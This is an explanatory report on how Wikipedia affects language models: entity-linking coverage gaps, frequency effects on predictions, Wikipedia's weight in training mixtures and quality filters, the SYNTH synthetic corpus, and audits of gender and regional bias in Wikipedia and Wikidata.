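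When asked which *Doctor Who* villain several named actors had played, the model correctly chose the Master, who had only 38 mentions in its training text. Févry and colleagues think that most of those mentions probably included the name of one of the actors. So a model can learn about a rare entity that keeps appearing with the same names. When asked which early aviator flew a plane called Jason, the model mistook Jason for the hero of Greek myth and answered "Icarus" instead of Amy Johnson.

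### Who has no label

A person without an article cannot be the target of a link, and so cannot be the right answer in LUKE or have an entry in the memory of Entities as Experts. Wikipedia's coverage bias therefore carries over completely into the list of possible answers. The effect is weaker in masked language modelling, because a chemist who has no article may still be mentioned in the article on her university, where the model can learn her name.

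A person with a Wikipedia article may still have no labels, because the labels come from links and articles do not link to themselves. Ada Lovelace's biography provides labels for Lord Byron and Charles Babbage, but none for Lovelace unless the developer adds them. Otherwise, a person has roughly as many labels as there are links to their article from other articles, however long and careful their own biography is.

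Developers then cut the list by frequency. Févry and colleagues kept a million entities, which accounted for 86% of linked mentions. But the English edition now has more than seven million articles, so a list of that size would leave out about six in seven of them. LUKE's list would leave out more than nine in ten.

A cut like this can make an existing skew worse. For example, if an encyclopedia had 80,000 biographies of men and 20,000 of women, and 40% of the men but only 25% of the women had enough links to make the list, the list would have 32,000 men and 5,000 women. The women's share would drop from 20% to 13.5%. These figures are invented, and the audits of the text cover the real gender shares, but the same effect can occur whenever one group has fewer links per article.

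Models differ in how they handle an entity that was left out of their memory. The model in Entities as Experts still retrieves the nearest entries, which may be for quite different things. One TriviaQA question asked where to find the Bridal Veil, American and Horseshoe Falls. The Bridal Veil waterfall had no entry, and the model linked the name to the garment. It still correctly answered "Niagara Falls", probably because it had identified the other two waterfalls. If the question had named only Bridal Veil, the model might have answered incorrectly.

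Even the entities on the list often had little training data. Févry and colleagues had about 17 million links for a million entities, an average of 17 each, so at most about one in six could have had 100 or more. They found that the model did much worse when the answer was an entity with fewer than 100 occurrences, a group that includes most of the entities in its memory if occurrences are counted in links.

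Many mentions also have no link because editors usually link a name only once. Févry and colleagues had labels for 12% of the 140 million mentions their software found. For the other 88%, there was no label to check the model's choice of memory entry against. Gottesman and colleagues also counted pronouns and descriptions such as "the team". They found 400 million mentions, and links covered 29% of them.

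A developer can add some of the missing labels automatically. Xiong and colleagues searched for alternative names, which finds a second "Lovelace" but not "she" or "the mathematician". Gottesman and colleagues used one program to identify names without links and another to group the phrases in an article that refer to the same thing. Methods like these give more labels to entities that already have some, but do much less for an entity that has no article.

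### Why frequency shapes the prediction

Entities with many links have another advantage, which follows from the mathematics of the task. As with hidden words, the best prediction matches the proportions in the training text, and here the relevant proportion is how often a link in a given context leads to entity e. Bayes' rule splits this into

P(e | context) = P(context | e) × P(e) / P(context)

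The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the best possible prediction is proportional to P(context | e) × P(e). The first factor is how typical the context is of that entity. The second is the entity's share of all the links, which does not depend on the sentence the model is processing.

Suppose Wikipedia has articles on two people named Robin Hale, a footballer with 900 links and a chemist with 100. If a sentence mentions Hale with no clue to which one it means, the best prediction is 90% for the footballer. Now suppose the sentence says that Hale studied at Cambridge, and that sentences linking to the chemist are five times as likely to say this as those linking to the footballer. The odds are then 900 × 1 to 100 × 5, or 9 to 5, so the model still predicts the footballer. It picks the chemist only if the context favours her by more than nine to one.

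| How strongly the context favours the chemist | Her probability with 900 and 100 links | Her probability if both were equally common |
|---|---|---|
| No clue | 10% | 50% |
| 5 to 1 | 36% | 83% |
| 9 to 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 20 to 1 | 69% | 95% |

This is correct as a prediction about Wikipedia. Of all the links with a five-to-one clue, 64% lead to the footballer, so a model that chose the chemist would be wrong more often. But the same model can make mistakes on other text. In an archive that mentions the two equally often, 83% of the sentences with the same clue would be about the chemist, and the model would get most of them wrong even though it had learned nothing false about either person.

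LUKE could store this preference in b, the fixed number its formula has for each entity. That number could settle at a value that reflects how common the entity is. The values for the two Hales would then differ by log 9, or about 2.2. This is an inference from the formula, and Yamada and colleagues do not discuss it. The entities' rows in the table could also encode the preference. In Entities as Experts, the memory entries would have to encode it, because that model has no such fixed number.

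A developer who knew how common each person was in the new text could correct the model's probabilities by dividing each one by the person's share of the links, multiplying by their share in the new text, and rescaling the results to add up to one. Developers seldom know the shares in the new text. The correction also requires the model's original probabilities to be accurate, and it can't help a third Robin Hale who was left out and so has a probability of zero.

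Detecting swapped names doesn't require the model to choose between candidates, but whether this avoids the problem depends on how the program draws replacements. Suppose it draws every person 100 times. Someone with 900 links then appears 900 times as an original and 100 times as a replacement, so a model given only the name should estimate a 90% chance that it is genuine. For someone with 10 links, the figure is 9%. The model would learn to predict that obscure names are replacements. Drawing people in proportion to their links would remove this effect. Xiong and colleagues say only that they drew replacements at random within a type, and they did not test for the effect.

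The same reasoning applies to next-word prediction, where the model predicts words about the two Hales instead of choosing an article. After "Robin Hale was born in", its best strategy is to favour the footballer's birthplace unless earlier sentences point to the chemist. Frequency also matters because a model has more chances to learn a fact that appears often in its training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall in trained models rises with how common a topic is.

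### Entity labels in 2025 and 2026

Today's large models generally have no separate table of entities. Févry and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed table cannot handle entities that are not in it, and that new ones appear every day. Researchers still label the entities in Wikipedia, and use the labels to study models or to decide what to train them on.

Gottesman and colleagues trained twelve models, with up to a billion parameters, by next-word prediction on the English Wikipedia. They kept the entity labels in an index, not in the training data, so that they could look up every passage that mentioned a particular entity and when in training the model processed it.

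Researchers found that frequency mattered a great deal even without an entity task. The best predictor of whether a model could answer a question was the number of passages that mentioned both its subject and its answer. This worked better than counting passages that mentioned either one, or counting visitors to the subject's Wikipedia page. The models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions, most of which concerned obscure facts. Larger models did better on pairs that shared at least 100 passages but hardly better on rarer ones, so at these sizes, a bigger model mainly widened the gap between well-covered and poorly covered subjects.

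The way the text refers to people may also matter. For facts that came up often, the largest model was more likely to answer correctly when the passages named both entities than when they used pronouns or descriptions. The difference was small except for the most frequent facts. This is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing it by replacing pronouns with names and training again.

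Other researchers have tried to change the frequencies themselves. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) use only the model's own loss to leave some facts out of the training text and even out how often the others appear. They do this because when the facts in the text contain more information than a model can store, it ends up knowing fewer of them than it could have stored. The shortfall is greater when a few facts are very common and most are rare.

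A version of GPT-2 with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on selected text from an annotated Wikipedia corpus, memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training. It matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full corpus. Standard training used the same annotated corpus, so the improvement came from selecting the data rather than from the annotations.

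The method could help or hurt obscure subjects. *Cram Less to Fit More* reports that it gives more emphasis to facts that are rare but learnable, which should help a chemist with 100 links relative to a footballer with 900. It also skips facts that the model seems unable to learn. If those are mostly about people with one or two mentions, the method would narrow the gap between famous and moderately known people but exclude anyone more obscure.

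*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company Pleias and several universities, cites two estimates of how much a language model can memorise, about 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. At those rates, a model with 110 million parameters can store between 27 and 50 megabytes, far less than the billions of words in the English Wikipedia. Any developer of a small model is therefore choosing, deliberately or not, what it will know.

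The Pleias team selected about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and used other language models to turn them into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and exercises. They then trained new models from scratch on this material. Most of the articles came from a list of 50,000 that Wikipedia's editors consider vital. The team used every section of the top 10,000 but only the opening summary of the remaining 40,000. They generated material from each selected passage 100 times, so an article's place on the list largely determined how much training data it supplied.

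To measure the effect, they asked their largest model about 500 of the selected subjects and about 600 others, matched for page views and for the share of people among them. The model declined to answer for 20% of the selected subjects and 67% of the others. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable statements about the selected subjects were correct, compared with 62% for the others. A similar model trained on general web text declined for only 7% of the subjects outside the selection, and 81% of its checkable statements about them were correct.

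The Pleias team trained their model to decline rather than invent an answer by including questions that called for a refusal or a correction. But the subjects it declined to discuss were about as popular with readers as the ones it could answer questions about. *It's All Training* acknowledges that the selection favours what matters to English-speaking Wikipedia contributors. About a fifth of the training text is in other languages, but English articles shaped that part too.

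## Wikipedia in the training of today's large models

BERT's developers took about three quarters of their training text from Wikipedia. Large models now often train on 20 trillion tokens or more, and the English edition has about 10 billion, so its articles make up roughly 1% or less of the recent mixtures that developers have documented. Wikipedia also affects training in ways that this share doesn't include. Some developers have chosen web pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia, and others have had language models turn its articles into questions and exercises.

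### Wikipedia's share of the mixture

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave Wikipedia extra weight when they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 because they considered it higher in quality. It supplied 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens they had collected, or 0.6%, but they set its sampling weight at 3%. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, which covered Wikipedia 3.4 times and less than half of the web pages.

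Other developers favoured Wikipedia in the same way. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) counted English Wikipedia three times in *The Pile*, an open collection of 22 sources. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) gave Wikipedia text in 20 languages a weight of 4.5% in the training data for *LLaMA*, the first of Meta's widely used open models.

Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of recent training mixtures. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data, trained OLMo-3. The institute had 3.69 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, and used 2.51 billion in the main stage of pretraining. That was 0.04% of the mixture, compared with about 0.1% for OLMo-2, based on the figures in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). About 2.4 million of the 6.7 million Wikipedia and Wikibooks pages were not used at this stage of OLMo-3's training. The pages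 dated from March 2023, while the newest web pages were from December 2024.

OLMo-3's developers reasoned that a valuable source can be too small to matter among the trillions of tokens in the main training stage, so it is better saved for midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens that follows. Their midtraining mixture doesn't list Wikipedia articles as a separate source, but 3% of it, or 3 billion tokens, is reading-comprehension questions that another language model wrote from Wikipedia passages. That is more tokens than Wikipedia articles contribute to the main stage.

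*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a mixture that favours Wikipedia more strongly. A German team trained the model, Soofi S, in Munich in the spring of 2026 and published the size and number of copies of almost every source. In the first phase of training, they used five copies of English Wikipedia and three copies of the best web pages, and left out web pages of medium quality.

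| Mixture | Wikipedia's share of the available text | Its sampling weight | Passes over Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |
| The Pile | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3 |
| LLaMA | 1.7% | 4.5% | 2.5 |
| OLMo-3, main stage | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |
| Soofi S, first phase, English only | 0.06% | 0.22% | 4.3 |

These figures leave out any Wikipedia text that reached the mixtures through the web. Many sites copy its articles, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

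### From sampling weight to number of passes

A small sampling weight can still mean that a model processes every article several times. If a source contains n tokens and has sampling weight w in a training run of T tokens, then

passes = w × T / n

The first phase of Soofi S's training used about 20 trillion tokens. English Wikipedia made up 0.217% of the mixture, or 43 billion tokens. The edition has about 10 billion tokens, so the model made 4.3 passes over it. The team had prepared five copies, but the phase ended before the model had used the whole mixture. In the second phase, English Wikipedia made up 0.32% of 6.58 trillion tokens, which adds another 2.1 passes. The model therefore processed a typical English article about six times, assuming the training run sampled the mixture evenly.

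The same calculation gives 2.8 passes for German Wikipedia. The developers gave German extra weight in the overall mixture, but they repeated English Wikipedia more than twice as often as German Wikipedia.

The formula also explains why Wikipedia's weight has fallen since GPT-3. To give the English edition a weight of 3% in a run of 20 trillion tokens, a developer would need 600 billion tokens of it, or 60 passes. *Olmo 3* cites earlier research showing that repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns, and its developers made at most about four to seven passes over any source. Seven passes would give English Wikipedia a weight of 0.35%.

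Developers can also choose when in training to use Wikipedia. NVIDIA trains its Nemotron 3 models first on a varied mixture and then on a smaller one of higher quality, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives Wikipedia as its example of a high-quality source. For that model, Wikipedia's weight in the mixture rose from 0.6% in the first phase to 1.3% in the second. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the same two-phase design for a much larger model, with the switch after 15 of 20 trillion tokens.

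In the second phase, developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model's parameters. The Soofi S team argue that during this phase a model most effectively consolidates what it learns. If so, Wikipedia's overall share of the training data understates its influence, but the team did not test this for Wikipedia separately.

Wikipedia's effect on a model's biases probably depends on the kind of bias. A model learns most of its general associations, such as which occupations go with "she", from the far larger body of web text, unless that text contains few examples. But an obscure chemist may appear on only a handful of web pages, so six passes over her Wikipedia article could provide most of what the model learns about her. Coverage bias could therefore matter even in a mixture where Wikipedia's framing bias had little effect. This is an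 inference from the proportions, and none of these papers tested it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training data mixtures behind their flagship models, so any outside figure for Wikipedia's weight in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a guess. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, checks separately whether they give the amount of data, its languages and its main domains, and whether outsiders could reconstruct it. A developer could disclose the total amount of data without revealing anything about Wikipedia.

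### Wikipedia as a standard for web pages

Most text on the web is of little use for training, so developers filter it. Several influential filters used Wikipedia as an example of good text. Such a filter can matter more than including Wikipedia in the training data, because it affects which web pages the model learns from, and web pages are usually the largest part of that data.

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to tell curated text from ordinary web pages. The curated examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier gave each new page a score s between 0 and 1, and a random draw then determined whether the page stayed in the corpus. By their formula, the chance of keeping a page was

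P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying in, and one that scored 0.5 had 2.6%. The random draw let in a very small number of pages that looked nothing like the curated text.

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) used Wikipedia alone. For each language, the team trained a simple model on Wikipedia to predict each token from the four before it, then applied the model to web pages and calculated the perplexity:

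perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Pretraining reduces this same average penalty per token. A page with an average penalty of 5 has a perplexity of 148, and one with an average of 6 has a perplexity of 403. Low perplexity means that a model trained only on Wikipedia finds the wording predictable. The team sorted the pages in each language into three equal groups by perplexity and let users choose among them. They noted that good text, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums, could land in the highest-perplexity group because its vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's.

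LLaMA's developers used the CCNet method and added a classifier. They trained it to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages, and discarded any page it did not classify as a likely reference. The cited pages reflected Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources, so a filter trained on them could favor news reports, journals and books even on subjects that Wikipedia does not cover.

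In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whose writing such a filter scores highly by rebuilding GPT-3's classifier and applying it to student newspapers from high schools across the United States. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The scores also did not match other reasonable measures of quality. For example, the classifier did not reliably score factual news sources above unreliable ones, or prize-winning books above others.

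This is good evidence that a filter can favour some social groups without using any information about the writers. It is weaker evidence about Wikipedia, because the classifier also learned from books and pages popular on Reddit, and any of the three sources could be responsible. The study measured the filter, not a model trained on the filtered text. If the filter has the same preference across the web, the model would get less text by people from poorer and more rural places, but that would still need to be tested.

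### What newer filters use

Developers have since tested other examples of good text. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Li, Fang and colleagues trained models on web pages chosen by different classifiers and compared the models' scores on a standard set of tests. The model scored 35.7 when the classifier used Wikipedia as its example of good text, and 41.0 with the best classifier. That classifier's examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that the researchers found this combination by trying candidates and checking the results on benchmarks.

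OLMo-3's filter uses the same two sources plus two collections of chatbot conversations. Its developers sort web pages by topic and quality, and may repeat the best pages in each topic up to seven times. This filter no longer uses Wikipedia as its example of good writing. The new examples have their own biases in style and subject, and we can't infer from the study of student newspapers which writers those biases favour.

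At least one newer classifier doesn't rate Wikipedia especially highly. *It's All Training* used an existing classifier to score the educational value of 100 documents from each of several collections on a scale from 0 to 5. Wikipedia articles averaged 1.64 and the best pages from a filtered web collection averaged 1.72, a difference well within the margin of error. A general web collection with lighter filtering scored lower, at 1.21.

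*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a paper from Apple, describes another method that explicitly favors web pages resembling benchmark questions. The method scores 10 million pages for this similarity, then trains a classifier to predict the scores of the rest. In tests with more than 500 trained models, it matched the accuracy of the DataComp-LM filter with about half the computation.

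Wikipedia could still have an influence here through the benchmarks. A filter that selects pages similar to SQuAD's questions, for instance, would tend to favor encyclopedic text. The researchers also found that larger training runs work best with less filtering. A small run did best with the top 3% of the text, while a run with a thousand times the computation would do best with an estimated 30%. A filter's bias may therefore exclude less text from the training data of large models than from that of small ones.

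### Rewriting the web in Wikipedia's style

Repeating the same text soon stops helping, so developers also use language models to rewrite it. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a language model paraphrase web pages in several styles, including question-and-answer and "high-quality English" like that of Wikipedia. They then trained new models on the paraphrases together with the original pages, a method they called WRAP. Training was about three times as fast as on the original pages alone.

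WRAP takes only its style from Wikipedia. The facts and the choice of subjects come from the web page being paraphrased, so WRAP does not pass on Wikipedia's coverage bias. It might pass on Wikipedia's habits of wording, but the paraphrasing model's version of encyclopedic style may differ from how Wikipedia's editors write.

Rewriting does not always help. OLMo-3's developers tested NVIDIA's synthetic web data and found that the questions and answers improved their model, but the summaries, lists of facts and WRAP-style paraphrases were worse than natural text. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that three ways of condensing Wikipedia articles or extracting their facts gave success rates of 38.1% to 38.7% on SimpleQA, slightly below the 39.2% for plain articles.

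Questions written from Wikipedia have done better. NVIDIA had a language model pick out factual statements from Wikipedia articles and turn them into questions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that adding these questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training raised its score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA from 40.2% to 50.2%. However, the format of the training questions suited the test.

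### How SYNTH turns editors' priorities into training data

The Pleias team trained models entirely on generated text, a corpus that *It's All Training* calls SYNTH. Most of its 58,698 source articles come from Wikipedia's vital articles list, which editors keep to help decide which articles most need improving. The list has five levels, from 10 articles at the first to 50,000 at the fifth. The team added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry after early tests revealed gaps, as well as some Wikibooks pages, mostly about cooking.

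To produce SYNTH, one language model writes a query about a passage, following randomly drawn instructions on the query's type, difficulty, language and intended reader. Another model receives the query, the passage and a similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The selected passages contain about 80 million tokens, less than 1% of the text in English Wikipedia. SYNTH also includes arithmetic and creative-writing exercises that do not depend on the articles.

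The team used every passage 100 times, but only the top 10,000 articles supplied more than their opening, so the editors' ranking had a large effect. Suppose three physicists each have an article with 15 sections, and each section makes one passage. The first is in the top 10,000, so her article yields 1,500 generated examples. The second is lower on the list and gets 100, and the third isn't on it and gets none. An editor who moved the second physicist into the top 10,000 to encourage work on her article could multiply her share of a future version of SYNTH by 15. Within the top 10,000, an article with 30 sections would supply twice as many examples as one with 15.

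People and things outside the selection can disappear almost completely. The team tested their largest model on 600 unselected subjects, 302 of whose titles never appeared in SYNTH. The model declined to answer questions about 74% of those 302, compared with 12% for the model trained on web text.

SYNTH probably retains more of Wikipedia's coverage bias than its framing bias, because Wikipedia's editors chose the subjects, while language models wrote most of the text. The team trained the helper models on examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of Gemini's tendencies may also have entered the corpus. The team did not compare SYNTH's descriptions of men and women, or of any other groups, with those in the original articles.

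The method has also spread beyond Pleias's own models. In the first phase of Soofi S's training, the English part of SYNTH, based largely on fewer than 60,000 selected Wikipedia articles, supplied 120 billion tokens, more than twice the 50 billion from the whole of English Wikipedia.

### SYNTH compared with ordinary Wikipedia text

To test the value of generated text, the Pleias team trained one 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and another on FineWiki's English articles. Both models had the same design, tokenizer and number of training steps. The FineWiki training made about 17 passes over 9 billion tokens. At first the FineWiki model could not produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so the team trained it further on conversations and test questions.

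| Training text | Average on 22 multiple-choice tests | Average on 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWiki, with further training | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

Other factors may have contributed to this large difference, so it does not show that a small selection of Wikipedia contains more useful knowledge than the whole. SYNTH includes practice at answering questions, and it also drew on what the helper models had learned elsewhere. Seventeen passes are well beyond the point where repetition stops being useful. The team also ran multilingual tests in every available language, which put a model trained only on English articles at a disadvantage.

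The written-out reasoning accounts for little of the gap. Without it, a SYNTH model scored 41.8% on the multiple-choice tests and 22.0% on the open-ended ones. However, SYNTH's model took about 2.5 times as many processor hours as the FineWiki model, once the team included SYNTH's share of the computing time for generating the text.

### Whether adding Wikipedia still helps

The best-known evidence against adding Wikipedia also comes from *DataComp-LM*. Li and colleagues trained models on four collections of web text, each with and without a set of extra sources that included Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, Stack Exchange answers and code. The extra sources raised the average score by one to two points for three of the collections, but lowered it by about one point for the fourth, the team's own carefully filtered collection.

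Good filtering can therefore remove the benefit of adding sources that people consider high-quality. But Li and colleagues added all the sources together, so the drop in performance could have come from the code or the books, and Wikipedia alone might have helped. The models were also small, with about a billion parameters. An average over many kinds of task can also hide a gain in one of them.

Wikipedia seems to help most with factual recall. Zhou and colleagues and NVIDIA's team both found gains on SimpleQA that were much larger than the one-point loss in *DataComp-LM*, although the scores are not directly comparable. OLMo-3's developers found a smaller benefit in reading comprehension. In a short training run, replacing part of the web text with questions about Wikipedia passages raised the average on one group of tests by nearly two points. Most of the improvement was on three tests,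 including SQuAD, so some of it may reflect practice on the kind of text the tests use.

A developer who wants a model to know about obscure people and places therefore has a good reason to include Wikipedia, while one who cares mainly about general reasoning may gain little from it. Even six passes over the English edition take up only about 0.2% of a run the size of Soofi S's. Leaving Wikipedia out would reduce the model's exposure to its biases, but some would still come through copied articles on the web and synthetic data based on Wikipedia.

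## Audits of the text: who is covered, and how

Researchers look for bias in Wikipedia's text by counting features such as biographies of women, mentions of weddings, and links from one person's article to another's. A count means little without another figure to compare it with, and several well-known findings weaken or reverse when the comparison changes. Most of this work concerns gender in the English edition.

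### Who edits

Most of Wikipedia's editors are men, but the exact share is unknown. Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, puts women at roughly 10% to 15% of editors. Wikimedia Norge, Wikimedia's Norwegian branch, gives a worldwide figure of less than 15%. Tripodi (2021), in *Ms. Categorized*, cites older estimates that 70% to 80% of editors are men, which would allow for a higher share of women.

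The estimates are uncertain because editors do not have to state their gender, so researchers depend on voluntary surveys. If men answer more readily than women, a survey will exaggerate their share. In *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, Hill and Shaw (2013) tried to correct a large 2008 survey for this. They used a separate survey of American adults to work out which kinds of people had been less likely to respond, then gave those people's answers more weight. This raised the estimated share of women from 17.8% to 22.7% among adult editors in the United States, and from 12.7% to 16.1% among all editors, an increase of more than a quarter in both cases.

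These surveys also count people, not edits, so someone who has written 500 biographies counts the same as someone who once corrected a comma. Even a perfect survey would therefore be a poor guide to who wrote the text a model learns from.

### How many biographies are about women

On 20 June 2026, 20.38% of the 2,135,812 biographies in the English Wikipedia were about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of Wikipedia editors who write about women. The share was 15.5% in the 2014 data used for *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* and passed 20% in December 2024. It has risen by about a quarter of a percentage point a year since then, compared with almost half a point a year between 2017 and 2020. Because Wikipedia has so many biographies, editors would have to add about 27,000 about women and none about men to raise the share by one point.

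Any editor can nominate a Wikipedia article for deletion, and others then discuss whether its subject is notable enough to have one. Tripodi begins with the example of the physicist Donna Strickland. In March 2014 someone created a biography of her, and within six minutes another editor marked it for speedy deletion. The article was soon deleted, and she had none when she won the Nobel Prize four years later.

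Tripodi collected all 22,174 biographies of men and women that editors nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. In April 2017, women were the subjects of 16.93% of all biographies but 41% of those nominated, as Hickey reports in *Francesca Tripodi on Wikipedia's gender gap*, so a woman's biography was more than three times as likely as a man's to be nominated. Women's share of all the nominations was lower, at 25% (Fortune, 2021). At that rate, a woman's biography was roughly one and a half times as likely as a man's to be nominated.

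Tripodi also examined the articles that editors kept after a nomination for deletion, because a decision to keep an article means that the nominator had underestimated its subject. This happened disproportionately often with women, which is good evidence that some editors doubt women's achievements too readily. It also means that the deletion process corrected many of the mistakes.

The age of the articles could explain part of the difference in deletion nominations. Women's biographies are newer on average, so if editors mostly nominate new articles, women would make up a larger share of nominations than of the encyclopedia even if editors treated everyone alike. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) handles this better by using survival analysis, which tracks how long each article lasts before a given event. Even so, it found that editors nominated women's biographies sooner than men's but took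 longer to agree on deleting them.

Researchers disagree about whether articles about women are also more likely to be deleted. Tripodi cites an earlier analysis of about 6,300 deletion discussions, which found that articles about women academics were no more likely to be deleted than those about men. But *"Too Soon" to Count?*, from the research centre CITAP, describes a later study by Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi, which found that articles about academics who were women or people of colour were deleted more often than those about white men with the same online presence or less. For training data, deletion matters more than nomination, because an article that survives stays in the text that developers download.

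### How the comparison decides the answer

The 20% figure seems to contradict Wagner and colleagues' finding that Wikipedia covered the women on three lists of notable people at least as well as the men. The women's English articles were also longer, with a median of 458 words on the largest list, compared with 412 for men. On the list of eminent people in the arts and sciences before 1950, the medians were 1,121 for women and 820 for men, but that list included only 88 women with articles.

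Wagner and colleagues point out that the list of people used to check Wikipedia's coverage can hide a bias. Suppose all the women on the list are extremely famous, but some of the men are only moderately famous. The women would then be more likely to have articles even if Wikipedia's editors set a higher bar for women.

*Women Through the Glass Ceiling* uses another test of whether women need to be more notable than men to get an article. If they do, the women who have articles should be more notable on average. The team measured notability by the number of language editions with an article about the person, and used a statistical model to adjust for profession and decade of birth. Among people born since 1900, women appeared in about 12% more editions than comparable men, but among those born earlier, they appeared in about 4% fewer. In a sample of 5,998 people born in the twentieth century,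 women also attracted Google searches from more countries, though the team could not adjust for profession or birth year in that test. The edition count is not independent of Wikipedia either, because editors of other editions may share the prejudices of English editors.

More recent studies use a whole profession as the comparison group. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar listed every tenured or tenure-track biology professor at leading American research universities, 2,104 women and 3,721 men. The women were significantly less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography until 2018, and the gap reversed in 2022, according to *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper. By 2024, 9.36% of the women and 7.47% of the men had one (WIA Report, 2026, *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers to Have a Wikipedia Biography*).

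These numbers correspond to about 197 women and 278 men, so women have 41% of the biographies. That is more than their 36% share of the professors but less than their share of the population. An encyclopedia could include a larger share of the women than of the men in every profession and still have far more biographies of men, if men held most of the posts that attract attention.

Among the biologists, the women with biographies also had shorter careers and fewer publications and citations than the men with biographies, which is evidence against a higher bar for women, at least in this field. Editors affiliated with Women in Red created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015, so their campaign probably explains part of the reversal. Bayer and Czarking0 also describe a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany. Women in science and technology were more likely than their male colleagues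 to have an article in the German Wikipedia, while in other fields gender made no difference.

The English Wikipedia can therefore have four biographies of men for every biography of a woman even though its editors favour women in some present-day professions. A model trained on the articles is still trained on four times as many biographies of men as of women, whatever caused the imbalance.

### People and places in Wikidata

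Gaps in coverage by country are large too. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) examined all 6,505,428 people listed in Wikidata on 6 August 2026. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of the citizenships recorded, but only 14% of the world's population. Norway accounted for 3.39% of the citizenships, but less than 0.1% of the world's population.

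Only 38% of the people had any citizenship recorded, and those who did had more than two each on average. The 53% is a share of these citizenships, so someone who lived under several successive German states could count several times. This repeat counting cannot explain the whole skew towards the West, but the exact ratio is doubtful. Dividing 53% by 14% gives an over-representation of Western citizenships by a factor of 3.8, while Kronk's discussion gives 5.5.

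Kronk also found that only 2.5% of the birthplaces that could be classified were rural, compared with a worldwide baseline of 27.4%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the method relied mainly on map coordinates. Kronk suggests adding coordinates to entries for villages and small towns, which implies that many lack them. Almost two thirds of the people had no birthplace recorded.

Women made up 28.7% of the people in Wikidata with a recorded gender, a higher share than in the English Wikipedia. The share varied by occupation, with women making up 11.2% of physicists, 50.2% of opera singers and 81.4% of nurses. Wikidata lists three times as many people as the English Wikipedia has biographies, so these figures are only a rough guide to Wikipedia's text. They are more relevant to models such as WKLM, which took its lists of similar entities from Wikidata.

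Other groups are harder to study because the data are missing. Wikidata records a gender for 80% of people, but an ethnicity for only 1.2% and a sexual orientation for 0.2%. Of those with a recorded orientation, 75.5% are not heterosexual, mostly because editors habitually record orientation only when it is unusual, so this figure is a poor measure of whom Wikipedia covers.

### What biographies say about women and men

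Research on framing bias has concentrated on marriage and family. In 2014, Wagner and colleagues identified the words that best distinguished articles about women from articles about men on their largest list. "Husband" was 9.2 times as likely to appear in an English article about a woman, and "divorced" or a related word was 4.4 times as likely. "Baseball" was 11.5 times as likely to appear in an article about a man.

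The figure for "husband" is hard to interpret, because the word would be far more common in articles about women even if editors mentioned men's and women's marriages equally often. The figure for "divorced" is better evidence, since the word applies to either sex.

*Women Through the Glass Ceiling* examined only the opening sections of biographies, where editors put what they consider most important about a person, and separated people by date of birth. The team took the 200 words and two-word phrases most strongly associated with each sex and counted how many concerned family, relationships or gender.

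| Year of birth | Women's 200 most distinctive terms about family, relationships or gender | Men's 200 most distinctive terms about family, relationships or gender |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | 30 | 4 |
| 1900 or later | 19 | 6 |

The difference was statistically significant only for the older group. This suggests that much of the contrast comes from biographies of people who lived when law and custom defined many women by their marriages. Editors may be repeating their sources' emphasis or adding their own, and the counts cannot distinguish between the two.

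The team also tested for a subtler difference, in how general the descriptions of men and women were. People tend to describe the successes of their own group in general terms ("a brilliant chemist") and those of outsiders as particular events ("she discovered an element"). They do the reverse for failures. If Wikipedia's editors treated women as outsiders, adjectives would make up a smaller share of the positive words about women than about men, and a larger share of the negative words. In the opening sections, adjectives made up 27.96% of the positive words about men and 25.53% of those about women. For negative words, the figures were 13.47% for men and 13.69% for women. Both differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but they were very small, and with so much text even a trivial difference can be significant.

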